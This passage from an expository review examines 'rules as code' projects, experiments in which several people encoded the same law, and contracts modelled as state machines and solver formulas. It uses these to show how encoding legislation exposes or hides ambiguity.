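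One group chose the Holidays Act, which gives employees four weeks of paid leave a year. Suppose an employee alternates between three-day and five-day weeks, and takes a three-day week off. She has used a whole week of leave if "week" means a calendar week, but only three-quarters of one if it means her average of four working days. She gets 12 to 20 days off a year under the first reading, depending on which weeks she picks, and 16 under the second. The team already knew that this ambiguity caused trouble in payroll systems. They drafted new text and code for annual leave but published neither, because both relied on a speculative redesign of the entitlement.

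The other group worked on the Rates Rebate Act, which reduces local property taxes ("rates") for people on low incomes. They rewrote three provisions in English, pseudocode and Python code. The discovery report prints the versions side by side, and their eligibility rules differ. In the English version, a ratepayer is eligible "if" she meets three conditions. In the pseudocode, she is eligible "only if" she meets them, so meeting them does not guarantee eligibility. In the Python version, she is eligible if and only if she meets them.

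The formula for the amount has the same trouble with brackets as the supplement for pensioners. With shortened names in the Python, the two versions are:

```
English:  income - base-rate / number of dependants x 10% x payment made
Python:   (income - base_rate) / (dependants * 0.1 * payment)
```

The base rate is $15,000. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a rates bill of $2,000, the results are:

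| Version | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| English, multiplying and dividing before subtracting | −$1,475,000 |
| English, subtracting first | $1,000,000 |
| Python | $25 |

The real maximum was $620. The team had simplified the formula and described the program as a very simple proof of concept, so these amounts are not a serious error in themselves. But all three calculations give more money to households with higher incomes, the opposite of the scheme's purpose. Comparing two test households would have shown this.

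Drafters and a programmer worked together, but mistakes remained in both the English and the code. The English formula fails for a household without dependants because it requires dividing by zero. The programmer replaced zero with one. A comment explains that this avoids the division, but not why someone without dependants should count as having one. The printed code for retirement villages sets "has a residential unit" to false and then requires it to be true, so no resident can qualify.

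A second team, which also included staff from the Parliamentary Counsel Office, worked half-days for six weeks in 2019 on entitlements under the Accident Compensation Act. According to Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration report summary* (2019), they found gaps in the act's logic that nobody had identified before. Drafters could close some of these, while others needed further analysis. The summary does not name any of the gaps. The team had expected a rewrite to shorten the rules, but closing the gaps tended to lengthen them. They also got better results when they wrote the code and the plain-language rules at the same time than when they handed finished rules to programmers.

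The team hoped to inform a later rewrite of the act, but the Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as code* notes that the exercise was not an opportunity to change the text. NZ Digital Government's *What is Better Rules* (2020) lists several follow-up projects, including a Wellington City Council pilot for its new district plan.

### A gaming regulation with its own code

New South Wales published a coded version of its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 together with the regulation itself, which took effect on July 1, 2020 and sets conditions for lotteries, bingo and promotional prize draws. iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable* reported that the state's Department of Customer Service put the code on a platform based on OpenFisca. Charities and businesses can use an online questionnaire that runs on the code to check whether they may run a game and whether they need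 official authority.

A team at the NSW Department of Customer Service translated the rules into code by hand and tested its interpretation on sample cases. In one case from the department's *Rules as Code*, a charity's bingo game takes in $4,000. The charity receives $3,900, expenses come to $100, and the prizes are worth $2,000. The charity's share and the expenses add up to the full $4,000, so the example makes sense only if the prizes came from somewhere else, such as a donor. An encoder who noticed this would have to check whether a donated prize counts as an expense.

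Digital NSW's *An Australian first NSW translating rules as code to make compliance easy* credits the initiative with reducing ambiguity but gives no example. The department's slides list "better rules" only as a potential benefit. Gadens' *New Trade Promotions Regulation in NSW* (2020), a law firm note, reports that the draft regulation changed significantly after public consultation but does not connect the changes to the coding. The NSW Government's *Community Gaming Regulation 2020* (2020) had not been amended by November 2024, after more than four years of public use of the code.

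In October 2020 the free legal database AustLII coded the regulation again, which took 24 hours according to AustLII's *Smart AI*. People could then compare two separate encodings of the regulation.

### "For greater certainty" in Canada

*Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (Perron and Logie, 2024) gives a much more detailed account of one doubtful clause, the definition of "navigable water" in the Canadian Navigable Waters Act. The Act was already in force when Martin Perron, a lawyer and developer at the Canada School of Public Service, coded the definition. He used Blawx, a prototype tool that lets lawyers build rules by dragging blocks on a screen, and checked his decisions with Anna Logie, who drafts legislation at the Department of Justice.

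The definition covers water that vessels use, or are reasonably likely to use, for certain kinds of travel or transport. It expressly includes canals. The water must also have public access, at least two owners along its banks, or the Crown as the only owner there. Section 2.01 adds that "for greater certainty" the definition does not include "artificial irrigation channels or drainage ditches".

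Canadian drafters normally use "for greater certainty" to restate something that already follows from the text. Here it doesn't seem to follow, because an irrigation channel can meet every part of the definition. Take a wide channel that is open to the public and popular with pleasure boats:

| Reading of section 2.01 | Is the channel navigable water? |
|---|---|
| It restates the definition and changes nothing | yes |
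| It excludes every artificial irrigation channel | no |
| It excludes only channels unlike ordinary navigable water | yes |

Perron and Logie decided that the clause was probably a real exception and at first excluded every such channel. A colleague who specialized in the act then told them that some irrigation channels resemble ordinary navigable waters in size and function and might count as navigable. So they narrowed the exception, adding a condition that section 2.01 does not state. They think their interpretation is likely correct but accept that further research could change it.

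A parliamentary committee had added section 2.01 to the bill. If someone had coded the clause then, the drafters could have asked the committee whether it wanted an exception, but by 2024 Perron and Logie could change only their code.

Canada's official English and French texts can also be checked against each other. In the English, it is unclear whether "artificial" describes only the irrigation channels or also the drainage ditches. In the French, "artificiels" follows both nouns and agrees with them jointly, so it describes both. The difference would matter only for a natural drainage ditch, which is presumably rare.

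Blawx has separate blocks for "it is false that" and "there is no evidence that". The Imperial College group needed a similar distinction to keep their program from refusing citizenship to foundlings. Perron and Logie also used Blawx to search for unexpected results. They marked every fact as uncertain and asked for every way water could qualify, which produced twelve answers. A drafter could check such a list for unintended cases before enactment.

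### Jersey marks only the logic

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office deliberately codes less. In its Computer-Readable Legislation Project, which started in 2023, drafters use colored highlighting, tags or a parallel version in restricted English to mark the words that express "if-then", "and", "or" and "not". Matthew Waddington, the drafter who leads the project, explained the method in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2023). The office relied on its own staff and two student interns, who turned the marked text into questionnaires and flowcharts.

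One of its invented examples looks like this in simplified form:

```
IF   the person is a commercial operator
AND  a manager of the person
        has an unspent conviction for fraud
        OR is subject to an alcohol banning order
THEN the person must not sell alcohol
```

The draft defines "commercial operator" as a body corporate in business for profit, other than a public house or hotel. The drafters treat that definition as another "if and only if" rule. They leave "body corporate" and "hotel" undefined, for people to interpret.

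Some of the problems came from the translation. For the rule "A person must wear a seat belt if the person drives", the questionnaire asked whether the person drives. If the user answered no, it said that the person did not have to wear a seat belt. But another law or a contract might still require one, so the drafters considered having the questionnaire say only that this section did not. As of September 2023, the project was working on invented examples and enacted laws, not yet on drafts.

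A drafter who marks up her own sentence will naturally mark the structure she had in mind, so the markup alone won't reveal that someone else could read the sentence differently. The difference is more likely to emerge when the official who requested the law runs a test case and gets a surprising result. The project aims to build a tool for running such tests. The need was clear during the pandemic, when governments added exceptions to Covid-19 restrictions so quickly that drafters and officials could unknowingly understand the same draft differently.

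### What "may" means to an encoder

*Issues with the use and coding of "may" in Commonwealth legislation* (Waddington, February 2025) contains an invented example that uses "may" in three ways. An inspector "may" grant a farmer an exemption. A farmer who holds one "may" import any animal, despite a ban on unhealthy animals in section 5 and regardless of what "may" be the animal's health status.

The inspector's "may" gives her a power to change the farmer's legal position. The farmer's "may" is a permission, which lifts a ban. The last "may" refers to a factual possibility and has no legal effect of its own, so a drafter could simply write "regardless of the health status of the animal". An encoder needs a rule for the power and another for the permission:

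```
IF   the inspector grants the farmer an exemption
THEN the farmer holds an exemption

IF   the farmer imports an unhealthy animal
AND  the farmer does NOT hold an exemption
THEN the farmer breaches section 5
```

Suppose the encoder mistakes the inspector's power to grant exemptions for a permission. The program then records that nothing forbids her to grant them, but not that an exemption makes the import lawful. When a farmer with a signed exemption imports a sick cow, the program reports a breach.

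Permission can also mean two things. In deontic logic, which deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, "may" can be compatible with "must", since anything a person has to do is also allowed. But when drafters write that someone "may appeal", they mean that the person is free to choose whether to appeal.

| Legal position | "May appeal" in deontic logic | "May appeal" in a statute |
|---|---|---|
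| She must appeal | true | false |
| She is free to choose | true | true |
| She must not appeal | false | false |

If O stands for "it is obligatory that", the logician's "may appeal" is NOT O(not appeal), meaning that appealing is not forbidden. The drafter's version adds a second condition, NOT O(appeal), meaning that appealing is not required either. "May not appeal" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the person is free not to appeal or that she is forbidden to.

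"May" can also concern what makes a document valid. "An enforcement notice may state a time limit" describes what a notice can contain. Waddington thinks the related sentence "An enforcement notice must contain information about the right to appeal" is probably a condition of validity, although it looks like a duty. A notice without this information may still bind a landowner if the sentence only imposes a duty on the official, but it has no effect if the sentence sets a condition of validity.

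Drafters can often avoid "may". Waddington rewrites the farmer's permission so that section 5 "does not apply" once the inspector has notified the farmer of an exemption. This wording also clearly leaves other bans in place. If section 6 banned the import of raccoons, whether sick or healthy, the original permission to import "any animal" might seem to lift that ban too.

The program takes as input whether the inspector has granted an exemption, so it does not need to decide whether she should. Waddington therefore argues that rules as code can work for rules that involve discretion, contrary to the common view. He cites New Zealand's accident compensation team, who coded a provision that required significant human judgment and found it no harder to code than the others.

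### Leaving the law open on purpose

A legislature may have good reasons to keep a term open. Suppose one party in a coalition wants to limit rent increases to 3 percent and the other wants 6. They may agree on "reasonable" increases and let the courts decide what that means. If a programmer insists on a number before enactment, the argument starts again and the bill may fail. A fixed limit could also become unworkable if inflation reached 10 percent, whereas a court could take the inflation into account.

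*Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), a set of responses to a draft OECD paper, develops the legal side of this argument. Jeffrey Barnes, a legal scholar, argues that every statute is incomplete when parliament passes it, and quotes an English judge who called judges "finishers, refiners and polishers of legislation". Events after enactment can raise doubts, so drafters can reduce doubt but never eliminate it. Louis de Koker adds that coded exceptions cover only the situations the coders anticipated.

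In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter written for COHUBICOL, Diver argues that the law protects people partly by letting them contest what a rule ought to mean. If a government publishes a program that applies its own reading of a rule, the people who wrote the rule also influence how it applies in individual cases, which is for the courts to decide. People who cannot afford a lawyer may have little choice but to accept the program's answer.

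A mistaken reading can also do harm on a large scale. De Koker cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income to claim overpayments automatically, though it was not a rules-as-code project. The government wrongly issued more than 400,000 welfare debts, worth about 550 million Australian dollars. In 2021 New Zealand legal researchers opposed enacting legislation as code because they thought it would undermine the courts and give the executive too much power, according to Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*.

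Jersey's drafters accept much of this. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project would publish code only as explanatory material and encode only the logical structure of the text. For example, a program can record that a jury must acquit if it finds the defendant's use of force reasonable, without defining "reasonable". Government departments, regulators and businesses could then add their own interpretations in separate layers, each more open to challenge in court than the one below.

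Some legal difficulties remain even if the code only explains the law. Barnes compares official code written during drafting to a worked example in a statute, where the rule prevails if the two conflict. He adds that a court could attribute the code's answer to parliament only if lay members could follow the analysis behind it.

Diver accepts that checking logic during drafting is useful, because nobody benefits from a condition that cannot be met or a reference to a nonexistent section. Diver later joined the Jersey project, so the critics and the drafters are closer than they might seem from the debate.

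Coding only the structure works well for a word like "reasonable", but people sometimes disagree about the structure itself. In the Louisiana telephone case, the court had to decide how "and" connected obscene language and threats. Another structural question is whether section 2.01 of the Canadian act creates an exception. Two lawyers changed their answer to it after speaking to a specialist. A drafter who marks up such a sentence has to choose a reading, even if she leaves every vague word uncoded.

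If the legislature left a sentence's structure unclear by accident, the drafter should ask what legislators meant and rewrite the sentence. If they left it unclear as a compromise, official code with a single reading would favor one side after the vote. Perron and Logie suggest writing separate code for each interpretation when a rule has received several. Doing this during drafting would preserve the compromise and let legislators see which cases they were leaving to the courts.

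### Still mostly prototypes

In 2020 the OECD described most rules-as-code projects as experimental and said governments had not yet scaled them up. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project recommends an April 2025 report to the G7, in which several leading practitioners call for new pilot projects and for coding to be part of drafting from the start. The Jersey office had an interactive mock-up of its drafting tool by early 2025 and planned to work on the idea with Singapore Management University until June.

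Australia has run a larger program. Over 18 months between 2024 and 2025, GovCMS, the federal government's website service, worked with 13 agencies to build 16 prototypes. GovCMS lists finding gaps and contradictions in legislation among the benefits but gives no example. The free trial has ended, and GovCMS now offers agencies a paid "sandpit", in which they choose a set of rules and help turn it into a working prototype.

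## Experiments in which several people code the same law

Most drafting offices wrote only one version of the code for each rule, so nobody could see which decisions another encoder would have made differently. In a few experiments, researchers gave the same law to several people and compared their code. None of the researchers planted known ambiguities and counted how many the encoders caught, so the evidence on detection is indirect.

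### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest laws to code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this for a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they gave 52 programmers the same driving data, and each wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand.

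The students worked separately. For one hour-long commute, their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute.

For example, on an invented trip where the limit is 55 miles per hour, the sensor records speeds of 54, 57, 58, 54, 62, 63, 61 and 55.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
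| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 5 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One ticket for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One ticket for each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

Whether there are five tickets or two depends on what counts as one offense. That question rarely comes up when an officer points a speed gun at a passing car, but it can't be avoided when a sensor takes readings continuously.

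The tolerance of 5 or 10 mph does not come from ambiguity in the law. A driver doing 57 has broken the limit on any interpretation, though an officer would probably let her go. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient. A programmer who adds a tolerance is therefore coding police practice rather than the text. Comparing only the total number of tickets mixes up the two kinds of disagreement, so an analyst looking for ambiguity would have to go through the speed readings one by one.

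Shay and colleagues told one group of students to implement the letter of the law. Some of these students found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The researchers also asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads where their own programs issued the tickets. All but one said no, and that one would agree only with a secret exemption.

The researchers also tried giving students a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. They recommend such specifications, along with rigorous testing, to limit the variation. But a specification mostly moves the choice to whoever writes it, and in the Griffith council election a certified specification contradicted itself. Robohub reports that Shay and colleagues wanted someone with real rule-making authority to make these decisions.

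### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The West Point students were programmers, not lawyers. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave a harder text, the Australian Copyright Act, to three research assistants with legal training. Each coder had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks in late 2020.

In the first week they coded sections 40, 41, 41A and 42. These sections allow "fair dealing" with someone else's work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The coders kept their files separate and could not talk to each other. In the second week they coded sections 31, 32 and 36, which cover the rights that make up copyright, the works it protects and the acts that infringe it. This time they began with a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of terms, then worked separately again.

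They used Turnip, a programming language that combines rules and exceptions, much like Catala. Turnip also has symbols for obligation, permission, prohibition and exemption. A coder declares "atoms", which are mostly named statements that can be true or false, and connects them with if-then rules. If two rules conflict and neither ranks above the other, the program produces no conclusion.

To measure how similar two coders' work was, Witt and colleagues divided the number of atoms they shared by the average number they had written, and did the same for rules. They then cleaned up the code and measured again. Cleaning meant standardizing capital letters and tenses, removing words like "the" and repairing rules that would not run. These are the averages for the three pairs of coders:

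| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the paper's introduction, Witt and colleagues describe the increase from 4.27 to 57.64 percent as a rise in the similarity of "encoded rules", but those figures are for atoms. The coders had just spent two hours writing a common list of atoms, so an increase was to be expected. The rules they submitted hardly converged. The 1.01 percent figure for rules comes from a single pair of coders with about one rule in common. The sections also changed between the two weeks, which Witt and colleagues acknowledge prevents a direct comparison.

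The bigger problem for finding ambiguity is that the measure compares text rather than results. In Turnip, "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the two versions have no rule in common even though they always give the same result. Conversely, the generous and strict formulas for the pensioners' supplement use the same four atoms, so they would score 100 percent on atoms even though they give different results for every disabled car owner over 65.

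### A song with a blank box

Section 31(1)(c) gives the copyright owner of a literary, dramatic or musical work the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially. It makes an exception for computer programs, which otherwise count as literary works. With shortened names, two of the coders wrote:

```
Coder 1:   eligible_work & ~computer_program => rental_right

Coder 2:   main:       eligible_work => rental_right
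           exception:  computer_program => ~rental_right
           exception >> main
```

The symbol `~` means "not", and `>>` ranks one rule above another. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and find the first more straightforward. But the two are not equivalent. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only if every one of its conditions has been established as a fact. Here is what each program concludes about a work that is otherwise eligible:

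| What the user enters | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a computer program | rental right | rental right |
| It is a computer program | no conclusion | no rental right |
| Nothing | no conclusion | rental right |

A song is a distinguishing case if the user leaves the question about computer programs blank. Coder 2's program gives the songwriter the rental right, but Coder 1's does not, because the input doesn't specify that a song is not a computer program. The disagreement comes from the coders' different assumptions about missing facts, not from any ambiguity in section 31. The same difficulty arose with foundlings in the British Nationality Act. The middle row is another example of Allen's distinction between "if" and "if and only if".

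Coder 1 made a plainer mistake with section 40(2), which lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when someone decides whether copying for research or study is fair. Coders 2 and 3 marked these matters as obligations, but Coder 1 wrote them as ordinary facts. Coder 1's program therefore treats anyone who decides the question as having considered them, so it could never detect an official who had not.

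Witt and colleagues point out the missing obligation, but they do not mention that only Coder 2 includes how much of the work was copied in the rules they print. Suppose a university official considers the other four matters but never asks whether a student copied two pages or the whole book. She has neglected an obligation under Coder 2's rule but met all her obligations under Coder 3's, unless Coder 3 dealt with the amount in a separate rule. The statute is clear on this point, and comparing the two programs would have exposed the omission.

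### What the coders found difficult

The coders did notice many vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. They put an asterisk in the description of any atom that a person had to interpret, which at least showed readers where a choice had to be made.

Witt and colleagues also list syntactic ambiguity among the difficulties. Their example is a paragraph about adaptations that refers back to "the first-mentioned work", so the reader has to search earlier lines to find which work that is. They conclude that it is the original literary, dramatic or musical work, and they don't describe a case in which another reading would change the result, so the paragraph may not be ambiguous, though it is hard to follow.

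Inclusive lists carry a different risk because a program may treat them as complete. Under section 36(1A), a court deciding whether someone authorized an infringement must consider matters that "include" her power to prevent it, her relationship with the infringer and any reasonable steps she took. A program that checks only these three would ignore anything else a court might find relevant, such as whether she profited. Witt and colleagues suggest a cautious name for the program's conclusion, `potentialCopyrightInfringement`.

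Provisions also overlap. Section 10 defines terms for most of the rest of the act, and section 43 is linked to the patents and trade marks statutes. Case law is a further complication. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), a court considered "research" and "study" separately, whereas Coder 1 had combined them in a single atom.

Some questions have no answer until a dispute arises, because they depend on the facts. Australian courts hear only actual disputes, so coders cannot ask a judge in advance what would count as sufficient acknowledgment. For the other difficulties, Witt and colleagues recommend reading each provision in light of the whole act and its purpose, turning to the courts' rules of interpretation if doubt remains, and testing the code against decided cases. They ran only preliminary tests of this kind themselves.

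### What coders think the law is for

Legally trained coders can also differ because they expect different things from a rule. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe a project in which three legally trained research assistants coded a 2019 Australian law on financial products and the regulator's guide to it. The law requires companies to state which consumers a product is meant for and why, and it mixes exact rules with clauses that call for judgment.

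Burdon and colleagues used three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword to make sense of the difficulties. A person with a technocratic mindset looks for a technological way to achieve the rule's purpose. One with a coherentist mindset tries to keep the law consistent and stable, and one with a regulatory-instrumental mindset asks whether the rule achieves its policy aim.

A rule might require a bank to take "reasonable steps" to sell a risky investment only to suitable customers. A technocratic coder might block every sale to a customer who fails an online checklist. A coherentist would look up how courts have read "reasonable steps" in related statutes, and would probably leave the decision to a lawyer. Someone with a regulatory-instrumental mindset would start from the regulator's guidance and the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A wealthy pensioner who fails the checklist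 but has taken independent advice might be able to buy the investment under the last two approaches but not the first.

Burdon and colleagues used the mindsets to reflect on their own team's work, and argue that complex legislation needs a combination of them. They did not assign a mindset to each coder and compare the programs, so their study does not measure how often a mindset changes a result. It does suggest why some ambiguities go unnoticed. Many projects take the plain reading of a text by default. Burdon and colleagues cite a 1987 encoding of British benefits law whose developers did not try to apply methods of statutory interpretation. If every coder reads that way, comparing their programs will not reveal ambiguities that only appear when the wider context is considered.

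### Who noticed "undue hardship"

The bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues examined how people with different training encode the same law. The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, who were advanced undergraduates or graduates, and six law students with professional experience. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs and six worked with a law student. Teams had up to five hours. The researchers recorded screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every 30 seconds, so they could often tell whether a team knew it was making a choice.

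Only the six mixed teams, those with a law student, noticed that "undue hardship" was open to interpretation. The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. Three of the nine teams without a law student came across one of the courts' tests for undue hardship and left it out. Two others used disability law's definition, which concerns hardship to employers.

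Six of the nine just asked the user whether repayment would cause "undue hardship". The Imperial College group had handled "good character" in much the same way, but on purpose. A reader could not tell from the code alone whether its author had deliberately left the judgment to a person or had copied the words without thinking.

Five of the six mixed teams' tools shared a bias: they applied a harsher test than the courts did. Three used only the stricter of the courts' two tests, and two combined both. The sixth told users to see a lawyer. Comparing the five would have revealed differences of detail, but none was as lenient as the more generous courts.

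Some good legal knowledge also never reached the code. One law student's flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt for fraud, so a user who also had a student loan would learn nothing about the loan. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program.

Only one team without a law student got the structure of the passage right, and it did so after its members disagreed. One partner thought the rules on different debts depended on each other. The other looked up the section, found an explanation by a consumer law organization and changed the first partner's mind. When pairs divided up the research, each partner tended to accept whatever the other reported.

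The encoders' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the use by court clerks.

### Compare first, agree later

A person who codes a law alone tends to find the problems that stop the work, such as a missing amount or a condition that makes no sense. The students who coded the speed limit could each choose a way of counting tickets and continue, so nothing stopped them. Their choices became visible only when the researchers compared the programs. Leith objected that people make the important decisions before they apply the logic, and comparing programs can expose some of those decisions.

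Having several people code the same law can reveal ambiguity only if they are free to disagree. Witt and colleagues wanted a single working program, so they had good reason to bring their coders closer to agreement. But doing so can remove the evidence of an ambiguity, or even add an error.

Section 40 provides an example. Coder 1 had one atom for the purpose of "research or study". Coder 3 had eight, and their names describe works that someone produced for a course, such as a lecturer's notes. To reconcile the two versions, Witt and colleagues suggest a rule that makes any of the eight sufficient for Coder 1's atom. In shortened form, it begins:

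```
work_produced_for_course | work_produced_by_lecturer | ...
    => purpose_of_research_or_study
```

Taken literally, the joint rule confuses the reason for writing a work with the reason for copying it. A company that copied a lecturer's notes to sell them would pass the purpose test, because the lecturer wrote them for a course. The coders' atoms differed because they described different things, and the joint rule hides that. Witt and colleagues themselves warn that adjusting a rule's structure to suit the programming language can accidentally change the rule's meaning.

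Coders still need to agree on some things for their programs to be comparable. In the first week of the copyright experiment, the coders used so few of the same names that nobody could have fed the same facts into all three programs. The West Point students' programs were easy to compare because they all started from the same data and produced tickets. Coders can therefore agree on the inputs and outputs and write the rules separately.

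The agreed facts have to be plain. If two people coding section 121 of the US tax code settled on the atom "owned and used the home for two years", they would never discover the question of whether the two periods must overlap. If they agreed only on the dates of ownership and the dates of residence, each would have to decide how to combine them. Arguments at such a meeting about what a term means are also worth recording before the group settles them, as are the differences between the finished programs, including the readings that the group later rejects.

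The number of encoders needed to expose an ambiguity depends on how unusual the second reading is. If each encoder independently has a one-in-five chance of choosing it, the chance that a group of *n* encoders produces both readings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ. This is 32 percent for two encoders, 48 percent for three and 89 percent for ten. Someone still has to test the programs on a case where the readings give different results. Language models can supply extra encoders cheaply, but the formula holds only if the encoders' choices are independent. Nine teams of computer scientists all overlooked the same ambiguity, and a tenth with the same training would probably have overlooked it too.

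## Contracts written as state machines and logical formulas

An encoder working alone can still find missing cases if the notation has a visible space for each one. One such notation for contracts is a table. Each row is a situation the parties can be in, each column is an event that can happen, and each cell shows which situation comes next. Computer scientists call this a finite automaton, or state machine, and call the situations states.

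In *Contract as Automaton* (2015), Flood and Goodenough argue that a well-written financial contract already has the structure of a state machine, even if its drafter never thought of it that way. They tested the idea on a simple loan agreement they wrote themselves.

### Sixteen cells for a small loan

An even smaller invented loan shows how the table works:

> 1. The borrower shall pay $550 on June 1. If the loan is current or late, this payment repays it.
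> 2. If the borrower misses the payment on June 1, the loan is late.
> 3. If the bank gives notice of a late payment, the loan is in default.
> 4. A borrower who receives such a notice has ten days to pay, after which the loan is in default.

| State | Borrower pays $550 | Borrower misses June 1 | Bank gives notice | Ten days pass after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | repaid | late | | |
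| Late | repaid | | **in default** (clause 3), **late** (clause 4) | in default |
| In default | | | | |
| Repaid | | | | |

The cell with two entries marks a conflict. On the day after the notice, the borrower is in default under clause 3 but still has nine days to pay under clause 4. Deleting clause 3 would remove the conflict.

The clauses give no result for the eleven empty cells. Most of these gaps are harmless. Nobody can miss June 1 twice, and if the bank sends a notice by mistake while the loan is current, everyone would expect nothing to happen. But the two empty cells in the payment column matter. If the borrower pays after going into default, the contract does not settle whether the loan is repaid or the bank can demand more. If she accidentally pays twice, it does not settle whether the bank must return the second $550. The general law would probably make the bank return it, but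 a drafter who sees the empty cell can add a rule to the contract.

### What a dash can hide

In Flood and Goodenough's agreement, a bank lends a company $1,000 in June 2014. The company must repay $550 on June 1, 2015, and $525 a year later. It must also pay its taxes on time, stay solvent and avoid bankruptcy. If it breaks one of these terms, the bank can give notice, and the company has two days to fix the breach. If it doesn't, everything it still owes falls due at once.

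Their automaton is deterministic, so each combination of a state and an event leads to exactly one next state. In mathematical notation, the table is a function δ: Q × Σ → Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ is the set of events. The full automaton also specifies a start state and the states in which the contract ends. According to slides from the Office of Financial Research (2017), the US Treasury office where Flood worked, the automaton has 27 states, 20 events and 45 transitions between states.

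The full table has 27 × 20 = 540 cells, and 444 of them contain only a dash, which means the event changes nothing. This is usually right. For example, a bankruptcy has no effect on a loan that the parties have already canceled. Flood and Goodenough call the decision to ignore an event "an important judgment call", but a dash looks the same whether a drafter made that judgment or never thought about the case. Catala's default for yes-or-no conditions has the same weakness.

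Comparing the table with the prose agreement turns up several cases that the paper does not discuss:

| What happens | Prose agreement | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| The bank hands over the $1,000 a day late | no stated consequence | no repayment ever falls due |
| The company pays the first $550 late, but before the bank gives notice | probably nothing left to put right | the payment has no effect |
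| The first due date passes while the company is sorting out unpaid taxes | the company owes $550 | the $550 never falls due |
| After a notice, the company pays in time but does not tell the bank | the default continues | the default is over |

Only the row in which the bank pays late reveals a gap in the agreement's wording. The agreement lists defaults by the borrower but none by the bank, so it is unclear whether the borrower could refuse the money if it came late. The other rows look like encoding mistakes.

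The unpaid taxes show how such a mistake arises. Suppose the bank gives notice on May 31, 2015 and the company pays its taxes on June 2. The automaton does not respond to June 1 because the company is in a default state that day. It then returns to the state "payment 1 accruing" and waits for June 1, 2015, which has already passed. An automaton stores only its current state, so it needs a separate state for a company that has both a tax default and a payment due.

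The description of one event is also wrong. The company promises that its assets will exceed its liabilities, and breaking this promise is a default. But the event that triggers the default is described as "Borrower's assets exceed its liabilities", so a solvent company would be in default. This is surely a slip, like the reversed comparison in the Catala team's published code for checking ages.

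In an earlier and longer version of *Contract as Automaton* (2015), Flood and Goodenough report that they started with the prose, but building the automaton clarified their assumptions and led them to amend the agreement. They do not list the amendments, so a reader can't tell whether they removed ambiguities, filled gaps or corrected plain errors. They had also made some progress with two standard agreements for swaps and currency trading, but set these aside because the detail obscured the main idea.

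Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that turning a contract into an automaton moves much of the ambiguity into the definitions of events. One of their events is "June 1, 2015, passes", and the automaton's transition table is the same whether this happens at the start or the end of the day. A company's payment on June 1 counts if the event happens at the start of the day, but if it happens at the end, the payment is too early and the automaton ignores it.

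### A pretzel bakery and its deadlines

A solver can check conditions that are awkward to put in a table, such as whether a long chain of deadlines fits together. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, present ContractCheck, a tool for agreements to buy a company. They chose these agreements partly because the drafters exclude statutory law as far as possible, so someone encoding one is less likely to discover that a regulation has already settled a question, as happened with section 121 of the US tax code.

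The user matches each clause to a standard block of text and fills in the names, amounts and dates. Every block comes with a formula. In the team's invented example, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, and the sale closes 28 days after signing. In simplified form, her duty to transfer the bakery becomes:

```
transfer_day = -1
OR (transfer_day >= 28 AND owner(bakery) = Eva)
```

The value -1 means the transfer never takes place. The tool uses the solver mainly to check whether the parties can perform each duty on its own and whether they can carry out the whole contract in at least one way. Further checks compare due dates with expiry dates.

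Eva cannot transfer the bakery because another clause gives it to a bank as security for her debts, which under German law makes the bank its owner. The bakery would need two owners at once, so the solver reports that the conditions are incompatible, and the tool displays the two clauses side by side. The contract still passes the check of whether the parties can carry it out, because Chris can pay on day 28 and withdraw on day 29, so that check alone would miss the problem.

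The deadlines concern Eva's guarantee that the bakery can make at least 10,000 pretzels a day. In the encoded version:

- Chris must complain within 14 days of closing, which is by day 42.
- Eva then has 28 days to fix the problem.
- If she fails, she has another 14 days to pay compensation.
- Chris's claims expire 42 days after closing, on day 70.

If Chris complains on day 42, Eva does not have to pay until day 84, but his claim expires on day 70. He cannot demand the money before it is due, and by then she can refuse to pay. To find such cases, the tool in effect gives the solver these conditions:

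```
28 <= complaint <= 42
payment_due = complaint + 28 + 14
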